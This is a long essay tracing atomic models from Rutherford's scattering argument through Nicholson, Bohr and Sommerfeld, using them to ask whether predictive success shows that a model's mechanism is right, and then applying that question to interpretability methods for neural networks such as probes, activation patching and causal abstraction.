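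Compound scattering, in which many small deflections add up, would typically turn an alpha particle by only a fraction of a degree in the gold that Geiger and Marsden described. Geiger estimated in 1910 that a single gold atom typically deflects an alpha particle by about 1/200 of a degree. He and Marsden had written of particles turning back within a layer of gold 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ centimetres thick. If each atom is two angstroms across, a particle crosses about 825 atoms in that distance. Because the deflections are in random directions, the typical total grows with the square root of the number of atoms. The square root of 825 is about 29, so the typical total deflection is about 0.14 degrees.

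Geiger's figure for a single atom may be too low. With a foil about ten times as thick, he measured a most probable deflection of 1 degree 40 minutes, more than three times what the same reasoning would give, so it is safer to start from the measured angle. A typical deflection of 90 degrees is 54 times larger, which would require a foil 54², or 2,916, times thicker. That is half a centimetre of solid gold, which an alpha particle could not get through, since a sheet of paper is enough to stop it.

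Of course, the particles that came back were not typical ones, and a random walk occasionally goes a long way in one direction. But the chance of this falls extremely fast. When many small random deflections add up, the chance that the total exceeds an angle φ is about

exp(−φ²/2σ²)

where σ is the most probable angle. For 90 degrees and a σ of 1 degree 40 minutes, this is one in 10⁶³³. The calculation is crude, because the formula is meant for small angles, and particles in a thick reflector slow down and become easier to deflect. Yet even a foil ten times as thick would give odds of only one in 10⁶³, against the one in 8,000 that Geiger and Marsden had counted. Geiger concluded in 1910 that compound scattering could not explain the reflections. He declined to speculate about what could.

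### Rutherford's single encounter

In a December 1910 letter quoted by Kragh, Rutherford told the American chemist Bertram Boltwood, "I think I can devise an atom much superior to J. J.'s." The following May, he published his idea that a particle that came back had turned round in a single encounter with one atom.

For this the atom needs a very strong electric field, and a diffuse sphere cannot supply one. The force outside a charged sphere increases as one approaches it, but once inside, the force falls again towards zero at the centre. If the same charge is packed into a tiny volume, the force keeps increasing almost all the way in. Rutherford calculated how close an alpha particle would get to a central charge of 100 units if it headed straight for it. The particle stops when all its energy of motion has gone into working against the repulsion, at a distance

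b = 2NeE/mu²

where Ne is the central charge, E the charge of the alpha particle, m its mass and u its speed. The answer is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹² centimetres, roughly a three-thousandth of the radius of an atom.

Most particles do not head straight for the centre. If the line along which a particle approaches would miss the centre by a distance p, the particle turns through an angle φ given by

cot(φ/2) = 2p/b

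To turn through 90 degrees or more, an alpha particle has to be aimed within b/2, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹² centimetres, of an atom's centre. Each atom is therefore a target of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. A gold foil 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ centimetres thick, like the one for which Geiger had measured the most probable angle, contains about 10¹⁹ atoms per square centimetre. Multiplying the target area by this number gives the fraction of particles that hit a target, about one in 11,000.

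The same formula gives the chance of any other deflection, so one can compare it with compound scattering over the whole range. In this table the figures for compound scattering start from Geiger's measured angle, and those for single encounters from a central charge of 100 units:

| Deflection greater than | Many small deflections | One encounter with a central charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |
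| 5° | 1 in 90 | 1 in 21 |
| 10° | 1 in 66 million | 1 in 84 |
| 30° | 1 in 10⁷⁰ | 1 in 790 |
| 90° | 1 in 10⁶³³ | 1 in 11,000 |

Thomson's theory had predicted average deflections well, but at two degrees the much better theory gives similar answers, so an experimenter who measured only typical deflections would have no strong reason to prefer either. At 10 degrees the two predictions differ by a factor of nearly a million. The rare large deflections were informative because Thomson's theory gave them a definite probability, which was far too small.

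Rutherford got about the same central charge from the ordinary deflections as from the reflections, which made his argument stronger than a single odd result that a fault in the apparatus might have explained. From Geiger's measurements on two gold foils, one nearly three times as thick as the other, he obtained charges of 97 and 114 units. He considered the reflection experiments too rough for an exact comparison, but a charge of about 100 units for platinum gave roughly the observed reflection rate of one particle in 8,000. He also expected the number of reflected particles to increase as the atomic weight to the power of 3/2, and for eight metals from aluminium to lead it did, to within about 11 per cent.

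Crowther had found that the deflection grows as the square root of the sheet's thickness, which seemed to confirm Thomson's even sphere. Rutherford showed that the same law follows from single encounters. A sheet twice as thick has twice as many atoms in the particles' path, so the target area around each atom that catches half of the particles is half as large. Halving the area reduces the miss distance p at its edge by a factor of √2. For small angles the deflection is inversely proportional to p, so the angle increases by the same factor.

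The number of electrons did depend on the theory. A concentrated charge produces an average small deflection three times that of an even sphere with the same total charge, so it takes less charge to explain the same measurements. When Rutherford reworked Crowther's data, these were the results, as Baily gives them, with the modern numbers added for comparison:

| Element | Charges per atom, Crowther | Charges per atom, Rutherford | Modern value |
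|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 83 | 22 | 13 |
| Copper | 181 | 42 | 29 |
| Silver | 320 | 78 | 47 |
| Platinum | 605 | 138 | 78 |

Rutherford's figures are still 45 to 77 per cent too high, but Crowther's are six to eight times too high. Crowther could not have detected the error from his own data, because his ratios were steady from one material to the next.

Rutherford could not tell from his formula whether the central charge was positive or negative, because an attractive centre deflects particles through the same angles as a repulsive one. Wróblewski (2012), in *The Centennial of the Atomic Nucleus*, quotes a letter of February 1911 in which Rutherford leaned towards negative. In the published paper he assumed a positive charge "for convenience".

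### A slow replacement

Physicists did not abandon Thomson's model in 1911. Rutherford had presented his work as a theory of scattering, and most physicists seem to have read it that way. The theory does not appear in the proceedings of the first Solvay congress, a meeting of leading physicists in Brussels that autumn, although Rutherford was there. Kragh takes this as a sign of indifference. Wróblewski finds it less surprising, because the meeting was about radiation and quanta, but he agrees that the theory aroused little interest. He suggests that this was because it explained hardly anything besides the scattering of alpha particles.

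Rutherford did little to promote his nuclear model. In his 700-page textbook of 1913, Wróblewski found a two-page summary of the 1911 paper and one further mention near the end. The chapter on atomic structure in Norman Campbell's *Modern Electrical Theory*, also from 1913, deals entirely with Thomson's model. In 1914 Owen Richardson's *The Electron Theory of Matter* still gave most of its chapter on the subject to Thomson and covered Rutherford and Bohr in the last few pages. Bohr, who met Rutherford in November 1911, remembered that they did not discuss atomic structure and that "the Rutherford model was not taken seriously".

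As Renstrøm and Bomark emphasise, Rutherford proposed no electron orbits in 1911. His paper therefore does not fit the dramatic story either, in which he sets electrons circling like planets and physicists realise that they must spiral into the nucleus. For his calculations he treated the electrons as a uniform cloud of negative charge, and he wrote that the stability of the atom "need not be considered at this stage". Heilbron regards the nuclear atom as an outgrowth of Thomson's research programme. Rutherford used Thomson's method of probing atoms and his argument from random walks, and the atom in his first calculations is in effect Thomson's with the charges rearranged, so that a point of positive charge sits inside a diffuse negative sphere.

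In 1913 Geiger and Marsden tested the scattering formula thoroughly. They used a screen and microscope that could turn to any angle around the foil, and compared counts that ranged from 1 to 250,000. Rutherford's formula held throughout, within experimental error. Kragh notes that this confirmed Rutherford's theory only as an account of scattering, because the new data had no bearing on how the electrons were arranged, which was what most physicists wanted a theory of the atom to explain. That October, Thomson gave the opening talk at the second Solvay congress, on the structure of matter, and defended his model at length. Rutherford mentioned his own model briefly in the discussion, Marie Curie supported him, and the meeting reached no conclusion.

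Physicists came to accept the nuclear atom because of the work others based on it. Bohr used it in 1913 to derive the spectrum of hydrogen. Kasimir Fajans, a chemist who had worked in Manchester and had not believed in the nuclear atom, wrote to Rutherford at the end of that year that Bohr's papers had removed his doubts. At about the same time Henry Moseley, who had begun the work in Rutherford's laboratory, measured the X-rays that different elements emit and found that each step along the periodic table corresponds to one more unit of charge on the nucleus. This gave the nuclear atom the connection with chemistry it had lacked. Kragh dates its general acceptance to 1916 at the latest.

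Spectra therefore helped turn physicists against Thomson's model, though differently from the usual account. His failure to explain them began to count against the model once physicists could calculate Balmer's lines from a rival one.

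## Does matching a spectrum show that a model has the mechanism right?

A model can reproduce a spectrum closely, as the nuclear atom did with Balmer's lines, and still be wrong about what happens inside the atom. Between 1911 and 1916, John William Nicholson, Niels Bohr and Arnold Sommerfeld each matched spectral lines far more closely than Thomson ever tried to, and each was wrong about how electrons move.

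### Nicholson's invented elements

Astronomers had found lines in the light of nebulae and of the solar corona, the Sun's thin outer atmosphere, that matched no element known on Earth. Nicholson, an English mathematical physicist, supposed that the lines came from simpler elements, from which the familiar ones had formed in the stars. His atoms resembled Thomson's, but each had a single ring of electrons circling outside the positive sphere. He gave coronium two electrons, nebulium four and protofluorine five.

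A disturbance can make the electrons in such a ring oscillate at right angles to its plane, and Nicholson took the frequencies of these oscillations to be the frequencies of the light. He could not independently determine how fast a ring rotated, so he set the speed by matching an oscillation to an observed line. By Heilbron's count in *The Mind that Created the Bohr Atom* (2013), nebulium then accounted for ten lines from nebulae to one part in 10,000, and coronium and protofluorine accounted for fourteen lines from the corona to one part in 1,000. *Nicholson's wrong theories and the advancement of chemistry* (Oxford University Press, 2014) adds that he correctly predicted lines from both nebulae and the corona before anyone had observed them.

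None of his elements exists. In 1927 the American physicist Ira Bowen traced the brightest nebular lines to oxygen atoms that had lost two electrons. The coronal lines come largely from iron and other ordinary metals that have lost many electrons in the corona's heat. Physicists took decades to identify them. *The identification of Fe IX and Ni XI in the solar corona* (Svensson, Ekberg and Edlén, 1974) matched eight of the lines with iron atoms that had lost eight electrons.

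There were signs at the time that Nicholson's model might be wrong. He considered only oscillations at right angles to the ring, but those within its plane would have broken it apart. Protofluorine could not produce the corona's prominent green line at 530.3 nanometres. According to the web page *Solar Corona*, more accurate measurements of the other lines did not improve his fit, though one would expect better data to help a correct theory.

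He also built the ordinary elements out of his invented ones and compared their atomic weights with the measured values. Helium was one nebulium plus one protofluorine, with a weight of 3.99. Radium took 101 pieces and came out at 226.8, against a measured 226.4. This close agreement is weak evidence because he had so many combinations to choose from. His building blocks, including hydrogen, weighed about 0.51, 1.01, 1.63 and 2.36, and any number above about 3 lies within 0.1 of some sum of these, so he could have matched almost any list of atomic weights.

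One of Nicholson's ideas did last, his suggestion that an atom's angular momentum (a measure of its rotation) changes only in steps. Max Planck had found in 1900 that he could explain the light from hot bodies if an oscillator exchanges energy only in units of its frequency multiplied by a constant, h. Nicholson calculated the ratio of energy to frequency for protofluorine's ring and got nearly 25h. (With the value of h that Bohr used soon afterwards it is 23.7, but Nicholson thought better values for the electron's charge and mass might make it exactly 25.) This ratio is also 2π times the ring's angular momentum, which led him to his suggestion. Bohr acknowledged the idea in 1913. The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri (2021) calls Nicholson's theory "wrong" in almost every respect and yet highly successful in its time.

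### Bohr's orbits and the helium test

Bohr did not set out to explain spectra. On 31 January 1913 he told Rutherford that his work did not deal with calculating visible lines. Soon afterwards the spectroscopist Hans Marius Hansen asked him how his atom accounted for them, and Bohr looked up Balmer's formula. Written for frequencies instead of wavelengths, it is a difference between two terms:

frequency = R × (1/2² − 1/n²)

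where R, measured from the lines, is 3.29 × 10¹⁵ per second. Multiplying both sides by h turns the frequency into an energy. The formula then describes an atom that can have only the energies −hR/n², and that emits light when it drops from one of them to a lower one.

Bohr could also calculate R. Suppose an electron of charge e and mass m circles a nucleus at radius a with speed v. The nucleus's pull keeps it on the circle, so mv²/a = e²/a², and its total energy is −e²/2a. So far any radius is possible. Bohr then allowed only those orbits whose angular momentum is a whole multiple of h/2π:

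mva = nh/2π

Together with the balance of forces, this fixes the radius of each orbit and therefore its energy:

a = n²h²/(4π²me²)

energy = −2π²me⁴/(n²h²)

Comparing this energy with −hR/n² gives

R = 2π²me⁴/h³

With the values Bohr had for the electron and for h, this is 3.1 × 10¹⁵, about 6 per cent too low. The shortfall was not alarming, because the formula uses the cube of h and the fourth power of the electron's charge, which magnifies small errors in either. Bohr's theory also gave the correct wavelengths for Paschen's lines, which Balmer's guess had missed, and replacing the 2 with other whole numbers gave series that nobody had seen. Baily lists the discoveries that followed: two ultraviolet lines in 1914, and infrared lines belonging to the numbers 4 and 5 in 1922 and 1924.

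Bohr's atom emits light at a different frequency from that of its electron's motion, though physicists had expected the two to match. An electron that drops from the second orbit to the first circles 0.25R times a second before the drop and 2R times a second after it, but the light has a frequency of 0.75R. Rutherford asked Bohr how the electron decides what frequency to vibrate at, since it seemed to need to know beforehand where it would stop.

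*The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)* (Kragh, 2010) describes others who were uneasy too. The Austrian physicist Paul Ehrenfest wrote that Bohr's treatment of Balmer's formula had "driven me to despair". James Jeans introduced the theory to a British meeting in September 1913 and found it convincing, but he said that the only justification yet offered for its assumptions was "the very weighty one of success".

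This success with hydrogen is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bohr knew the answer he had to reach. Heilbron finds four justifications for the quantum rule in Bohr's first paper, and they contradict one another. One gets a necessary factor of one half by averaging the electron's orbital frequency before and after the nucleus captures it, with the frequency before capture taken to be zero. Vickers (2012), a philosopher of science, argues in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* that this derivation need not have persuaded anyone, since Bohr had adjusted his assumptions until they gave the known lines.

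Helium was a better test of Bohr's theory. In the 1890s the astronomer Edward Pickering had found lines in the star ζ Puppis that fitted Balmer's formula if n could also be a half-number, such as 2½. Astronomers attributed them to hydrogen in some unusual condition, and in 1912 Alfred Fowler produced similar lines in a laboratory tube containing hydrogen and helium. Bohr's theory allowed only whole numbers. But a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons is like a hydrogen atom with twice the charge on its nucleus, which makes R four times as large. Since 4/n² is the same as 1/(n/2)², whole numbers for helium can look like half-numbers for hydrogen. Bohr therefore assigned the lines to helium, and Evan Evans, in Rutherford's laboratory, found the strongest of Fowler's lines in helium carefully purified of hydrogen.

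Fowler objected that the measured ratio of the two constants was 4.0016, and the difference from 4 was too large to be an error of measurement. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as immovable. In fact the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of gravity, and the nucleus moves a little more in hydrogen because it is lighter. If M is the mass of the hydrogen nucleus and helium's is four times as large, the ratio becomes

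4 × (1 + m/M)/(1 + m/4M)

With M about 1,850 times m, this is 4.0016. Bohr got this value by removing a simplification, without adding an adjustable number. Fowler accepted the calculation, but the following year he maintained that one could assign the lines to helium without accepting Bohr's theory. Evans then looked for further helium lines that, under Bohr's theory, had to lie very close to the ordinary hydrogen ones, about a quarter of a nanometre away for the red line. He wrote that the theory was wrong if these lines were absent, and he found them.

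When Einstein heard about the helium result, he reportedly said that Bohr's theory "must then be right". Much of it was right, and physicists still think that an atom has a set of definite energies and emits light when it passes from one to another. But in the quantum mechanics of the 1920s, an electron in an atom does not travel along a path, so the new theory dropped the circular orbits Bohr had used to calculate those energies.

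### Sommerfeld's ellipses

With a good enough instrument, what looks like a single hydrogen line can be seen to be several lines very close together. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley noticed this fine structure in 1887, and Bohr's circular orbits did not explain it. Sommerfeld, whose colloquium had once studied Thomson's model, took up the problem using Bohr's atom.

He let the electron move in ellipses as well as circles. A second whole number, k, determined the shape of each orbit, so there was one possible shape for n = 1, two for n = 2 and three for n = 3. In ordinary mechanics this changes nothing, since all the orbits with the same n have the same energy. But an electron in a narrow ellipse moves very fast when it passes close to the nucleus, and according to Einstein's theory of relativity its mass increases with its speed. The ellipse then slowly turns, or precesses, and its energy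 shifts slightly:

energy = −(hR/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²) × (n/k − 3/4) + …]

α is a constant of about 1/137, and the dots stand for much smaller terms. For n = 2, n/k − 3/4 is 5/4 when k = 1 and 1/4 when k = 2. The two energies therefore differ by α²/4, or about one part in 75,000, which splits hydrogen's red line into components about 0.016 nanometres apart.

Sommerfeld's formula predicted the size of the fine-structure splitting, because it had nothing he could adjust. The existence of the extra lines was hardly a prediction, since he already knew about them and probably hoped that a second whole number would account for them. Friedrich Paschen measured the lines and wrote to him in 1916 that they agreed "everywhere most beautifully" with the formula. Einstein called the theory a revelation. Planck compared it to the prediction of Neptune, which would imply that the elliptical orbits were as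 real as the planet.

In 1928 the British physicist Paul Dirac derived the energies of hydrogen from a new theory that combined quantum mechanics with relativity. His formula was identical to Sommerfeld's. But Dirac's theory has no elliptical orbits, and physicists attribute the fine structure to the electron's spin, an intrinsic angular momentum that nobody had proposed in 1916. The quantum mechanics of 1925, which had already discarded the orbits, did not give the exact formula, so in this respect the old theory was better than its immediate successor.

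Sommerfeld's formula matched experiment less well than it matched Dirac's theory. The formula gives an atom's possible energies but not which jumps between them occur. For the red line, an electron can start in any of three orbits and end in either of two, which gives six possible jumps, but measurements did not support the assumption that all such jumps occur. Physicists added rules about which lines should appear and how bright they should be. *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* (Vickers, 2018) cites research by Kragh that found six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926, all imperfect and differing only in these rules. Some experimenters thought the theory had failed, and one wrote in 1924 that there was no good explanation of hydrogen's double lines.

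Most physicists were untroubled because stray electric fields in a discharge tube disturb the lines, the measurements were difficult, and the mismatch was more in the lines' brightness than in their position. These reasons were sensible, and some were correct, but they also made it hard for any measurement of hydrogen to count against the elliptical orbits.

### From successful prediction to truth

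Einstein's remark about Bohr is an example of an argument that many philosophers defend. They argue that if a theory were badly wrong about electrons, it would take a miracle for its predictions to be correct to five figures. This argument supports scientific realism, the view that the success of our best theories gives us good reason to believe what they claim about things nobody can observe directly.

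Realists don't count every kind of success. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Prediction versus Accommodation* traces a long dispute over whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a fact than for accommodating (fitting) one already known. William Whewell held in the nineteenth century that a theory cannot correctly predict something surprising by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. Many philosophers now ask whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory, regardless of when the fact was discovered. By this standard, Bohr's theory predicted Fowler's ratio of 4.0016, although Fowler had measured it before Bohr calculated it.

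The philosopher Patrick Maher used a thought experiment to show why prediction seems to matter. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and the first 99 prove correct. Both have written the same list, but most of us would trust the second person's final entry far more, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable way of knowing how the coin will land.

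Still, accommodation can be good evidence. Suppose someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and finds that 30 per cent are black. The hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the urn's tickets are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. Only one number could be adjusted, and a different urn would have given a different number. Nicholson's atomic weights were poor evidence because he could choose among so many combinations. A successful prediction is often a sign that the theorist lacked this freedom, and a precise one leaves less room for luck. Even the most famous predictions may owe some of their reputation to hindsight. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict three unknown elements, but Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, conclude that accommodating known elements, notably argon,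 did as much for the table's acceptance as the predictions did.

A realist can dismiss Nicholson fairly easily, since his coronal fit was moderate and better data did not improve it. The helium ratio and the fine structure are harder to dismiss, because they are the kind of precise, unforced success that realists ask for.

### Which parts of the theory did the work?

Realists usually answer that a theory can succeed without being entirely true. On this view, called selective realism, a success supports only the parts of the theory that produced that success, and the rest may be false. But as Vickers spelled out in 2012, this answer requires every assumption the derivation needs to be at least roughly true. If a derivation needs five assumptions and one is badly false, the other four do not explain the success.

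Bohr's theory comes close to meeting this requirement. Norton has shown that one can obtain R almost without orbits, following a version of the argument that Bohr gave at the end of 1913. One takes Balmer's formula as given and reads off the energies −hR/n². For very large n, neighbouring energies lie so close together that the atom should behave as ordinary physics requires, and the frequency of the light should equal the frequency of the electron's motion. A drop from n to n − 1 then gives light with a frequency of about 2R/n³, while ordinary mechanics gives the frequency of motion on the right below:

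2R/n³ = (√2/π) × (hR/n²)^(3/2) / (e²√m)

The n³ cancels, and solving for R gives 2π²me⁴/h³ again. This argument doesn't depend on what the electron does when n is small, where Bohr's circular orbits were most wrong.

Vickers pointed out that the argument still uses orbits for very large n, and that the correction that satisfied Fowler relies on the nucleus wobbling as the electron orbits it. The wobble seems the smaller problem, since modern quantum mechanics makes the same correction to the electron's mass without orbits.

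He thought the strategy was almost certainly hopeless for Sommerfeld. Suppose the true assumptions in Sommerfeld's theory were enough to derive the fine structure. Because they are true, modern quantum mechanics also contains them, so a physicist today could derive the fine structure from them without mentioning spin. But according to the textbooks, spin causes the fine structure, so Sommerfeld must have relied on something false.

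### Luck, cancelling errors or shared structure

Many physicists have attributed Sommerfeld's success to luck. Ralph Kronig called it "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". A more specific version of this view is that Sommerfeld made two mistakes, using the wrong mechanics and leaving out spin, and that they happen to cancel for hydrogen.

By 2018 Vickers had changed his mind about Sommerfeld, and he tested the idea that two errors had cancelled, beginning with hydrogen without relativity. If two errors cancel, correcting only one of them should make the answer wrong. Semi-classical theory, which lies between ordinary mechanics and full quantum mechanics, drops one term from the quantum equation. Sommerfeld had required two quantities, one for the electron's motion around the nucleus and one for its motion towards and away from it, to be whole multiples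 of h. The semi-classical theory adds a half to each multiple. The energy depends only on the sum of the two multiples, and the two halves make one, so the sum is still a whole number and correcting Sommerfeld's rule alone leaves the energies the same. The missing term in the mechanics makes no difference to the energies either, so the two errors were not cancelling each other.

Vickers notes that Dirac never assumed spin. He looked for a quantum equation that was consistent with relativity, and spin followed from it. Making Sommerfeld's theory consistent with relativity instead makes its elliptical orbits precess. Vickers argues that precession and spin play the same role, since each supplies what the theory needs for total angular momentum to stay constant. He draws on a 1983 paper by the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn. Sommerfeld had simplified his calculation by working in a rotating frame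 of reference, in which the ellipse no longer precesses, and Biedenharn found a matching step in Dirac's calculation that makes the spin disappear in the same way. If this is right, Sommerfeld succeeded because his theory had the same mathematical structure as Dirac's later theory, even though he was wrong about what was moving.

A calculation by the physicist Stefan Keppeler seems to support the opposite conclusion. Working in the relativistic semi-classical theory, he added the missing halves to Sommerfeld's rules but left out spin, and got the wrong fine structure. When he included spin, he recovered the right formula. It looks very much as if Sommerfeld's two omissions cancelled each other out. Vickers objects that "spin" in the semi-classical theory differs from spin in Dirac's theory, where it is so built into the equations that one cannot remove it to see what changes.

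That objection is partly fair, but it puts Vickers in an awkward position. He relied on this kind of test for hydrogen without relativity, where he corrected one error at a time within the semi-classical theory, but he rejects it for the fine structure, where it counts against him. He answers that his earlier comparison needed only the structure that the semi-classical theory shares with the full one. He may be right, but the realist explanation is much more secure for Bohr's energies than for Sommerfeld's splitting.

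Vickers also points out that hydrogen's energies are unusually easy to get right, which holds whoever wins this dispute. Circular and elliptical orbits both give the right energies, and so do both whole-number and half-integer multiples. In many other problems a small mistake at the start spoils the prediction, as an error in the Sun's position would spoil a forecast of how long an eclipse will last. A precise success is strong evidence for a theory only if other theories would probably have failed, and for hydrogen several quite different ones succeed. Physicists could hardly have known this in 1916, when they had only one theory that worked.

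Physicists at the time also could not have known which parts of Sommerfeld's theory to believe. They would have needed Dirac's equation to identify the structure that the two theories share. Vickers accepts that in 1916 Sommerfeld's success should have raised confidence in the orbits too, though by less than confidence in the mathematics. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that past scientists would have found this kind of separation between parts of a theory unintelligible. That may be too strong, since a few physicists, such as Peter Debye, grew sceptical of the orbits. Bohr himself wrote in January 1926 that the exactness of the agreement with experiment had tempted physicists into applying mechanics too crudely.

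Rutherford's 1911 model predicted no spectral lines, but it correctly put the charge at the centre, because his scattering evidence depended on where the charge was. Sommerfeld's model got every term in hydrogen's energies right, even though the electron does not move in ellipses as the model assumed. The nuclear atom improved on Thomson's without a detailed fit to spectra, and the later fit was not enough to show that the orbits were real.

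## What would make an explanation of a neural network right about its mechanism?

Nothing in the atom corresponds to Sommerfeld's elliptical orbits, and some philosophers of neuroscience hold that a model needs this kind of correspondence to explain a phenomenon. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a mathematical model is explanatory only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Its variables should stand for identifiable parts or activities, and the dependencies between variables should correspond to causal relations between those parts or activities. A model that doesn't meet these conditions only redescribes the phenomenon, even if it predicts it well.

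The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model concerns people who wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel and gradually speed up. At a certain speed, the fingers switch to moving as mirror images. The model predicts the switch, but its main variable is the phase difference between the fingers, which is not a part of the nervous system. Balmer's formula similarly predicts the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines without describing the parts of the atom. Thomson's model is partly right about the mechanism, because atoms do contain electrons, though not the sphere of positive charge in which he placed them.

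Requiring every part of a model to correspond to a real part of the mechanism would rule out many models, because most include some term for convenience. Under a milder version of the condition, a model explains to the extent that its parts correspond to real ones. Explanations of neural networks need the milder version because they deliberately leave out most of the weights.

### Two programs with the same outputs

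The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can compute it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". Each program works out two intermediate values and then combines them:

| Input (A, B) | A or B | A and B | Output of the first program | A and not B | B and not A | Output of the second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
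| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two programs give the same output on all four possible inputs, so watching a machine's outputs could never show which program it runs, but an intervention can. Suppose we run the machine on (1, 1) and record the first intermediate value, then run it on (0, 0) but overwrite the first intermediate value with the recorded one. In the first program, "A or B" becomes 1 while "A and B" stays 0, so the output changes to 1. In the second program, "A and not B" is 0 for both inputs, so the output is still 0.

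Some swaps don't distinguish the two programs. For instance, copying the first value from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0) gives 1 in both. There are 12 ways to copy the value from one input into a run on a different one, and the programs give different outputs in only six of them.

The test also requires knowing where the machine stores its first intermediate value. Nobody has labelled the parts of a neural network, and most of the difficulties in explaining networks come from having to find them.

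### From predicting outputs to leaving nothing out

An explanation of a network can make several claims, which form a ladder from the easiest to establish to the hardest:

| Claim | Usual test | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation predicts the outputs | Compare its predictions with the outputs on many inputs | The network may produce those outputs in another way |
| The activations contain the information it names | Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the information from them | The network may not use the information |
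| Changing the parts it names has the effects it predicts | Intervene on those parts | The change may work by a route that the network does not normally use |
| It leaves nothing important out | Disable everything else | The disabled parts may matter on other inputs |

Networks with the same design and perfect accuracy can still differ inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 small networks, each with six hidden units, that read a string of 0s and 1s and always correctly report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. To find which units carry the running answer, the researchers copied the activations of a few units from one run into another and checked whether the output followed the copied values. For the output to follow them more than 90 per cent of the time, the researchers had to copy two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen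 and four in one.

Reading information from activations involves looking inside the network, but it reveals little about the mechanism. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a single neuron to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A probe would still read the subject's gender from it perfectly, and would correctly show that the information is there.

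Interventions test whether the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues distinguish between interventions that show a part is necessary for a behaviour and those that show it is sufficient. A part is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if copying its activations from a run that has the relevant information into a run without that information makes the behaviour appear. A part can be sufficient without being necessary, for example when another part can do the same job.

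The claim that an explanation leaves nothing out is the hardest to test. Researchers usually test it by measuring circuit faithfulness, which is how well a circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. (The faithfulness of a chatbot's stated reasoning is a separate matter.) Ideally, disabling every connection outside the circuit would not change what the network does on the task, but in practice the standard is lower. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, uses the smallest circuits that recover at least 80 per cent of the original performance. These circuits are small, since 10,000 connections make up less than 1 per cent of such a network.

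A faithful circuit may also be less specific than its name suggests. In one comparison in *GKnow*, a circuit found on examples that depend on a gender stereotype did better on pronoun examples than the circuit found on those pronoun examples. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. The assumptions it lists for activation patching include that the chosen parts account for all the causal pathways and that patching does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant.

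### Matching a whole algorithm

To test an entire algorithm against a network, many researchers use causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as systems of variables in which some values determine others. One pairs each variable of the algorithm with its own group of variables in the network, and states which activations count as which value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions always have matching effects:

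τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps that intervention to the corresponding one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation alone does not fix where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is, so the pairing has to specify that.

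The standard intervention is the swap from the XOR example, called an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. In a network this is activation patching. The test makes the same swap in the network and in the algorithm and compares their outputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange accuracy as the proportion of swaps after which the two outputs agree. Suppose a machine computes XOR as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", and a researcher mistakes the place where it stores "A and not B" for the place where it stores "A or B". The researcher's prediction is right for 10 of 16 swaps, including the four that swap an input with itself and change nothing, so the interchange accuracy is 62.5 per cent. This graded score is useful because the definition itself is all or nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations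 Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the definition for this, since explanations can be partly right.

A variable of the algorithm need not correspond to a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that looks at two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. In the network, one neuron is active when the first object's number is larger than the second's, and another is active when it is smaller. Neither neuron alone represents whether the objects match, but they match exactly when both neurons are zero.

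In a network trained on this task, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but researchers found a match after rotating the space of activations. This means describing the same activations along new axes, each a mixture of many neurons. The new description is called an alignment map, and a program learns it by adjusting the map until swaps along the new axes give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Because the program chooses the map to pass the test, a good score is weaker evidence than it would be if the map had been fixed in advance.

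### How many explanations pass?

If several explanations pass every test that a method applies, the method cannot single out one of them. Similarly, statisticians say a model lacks identifiability when different settings of it fit the data equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough that they could check the possibilities one by one.

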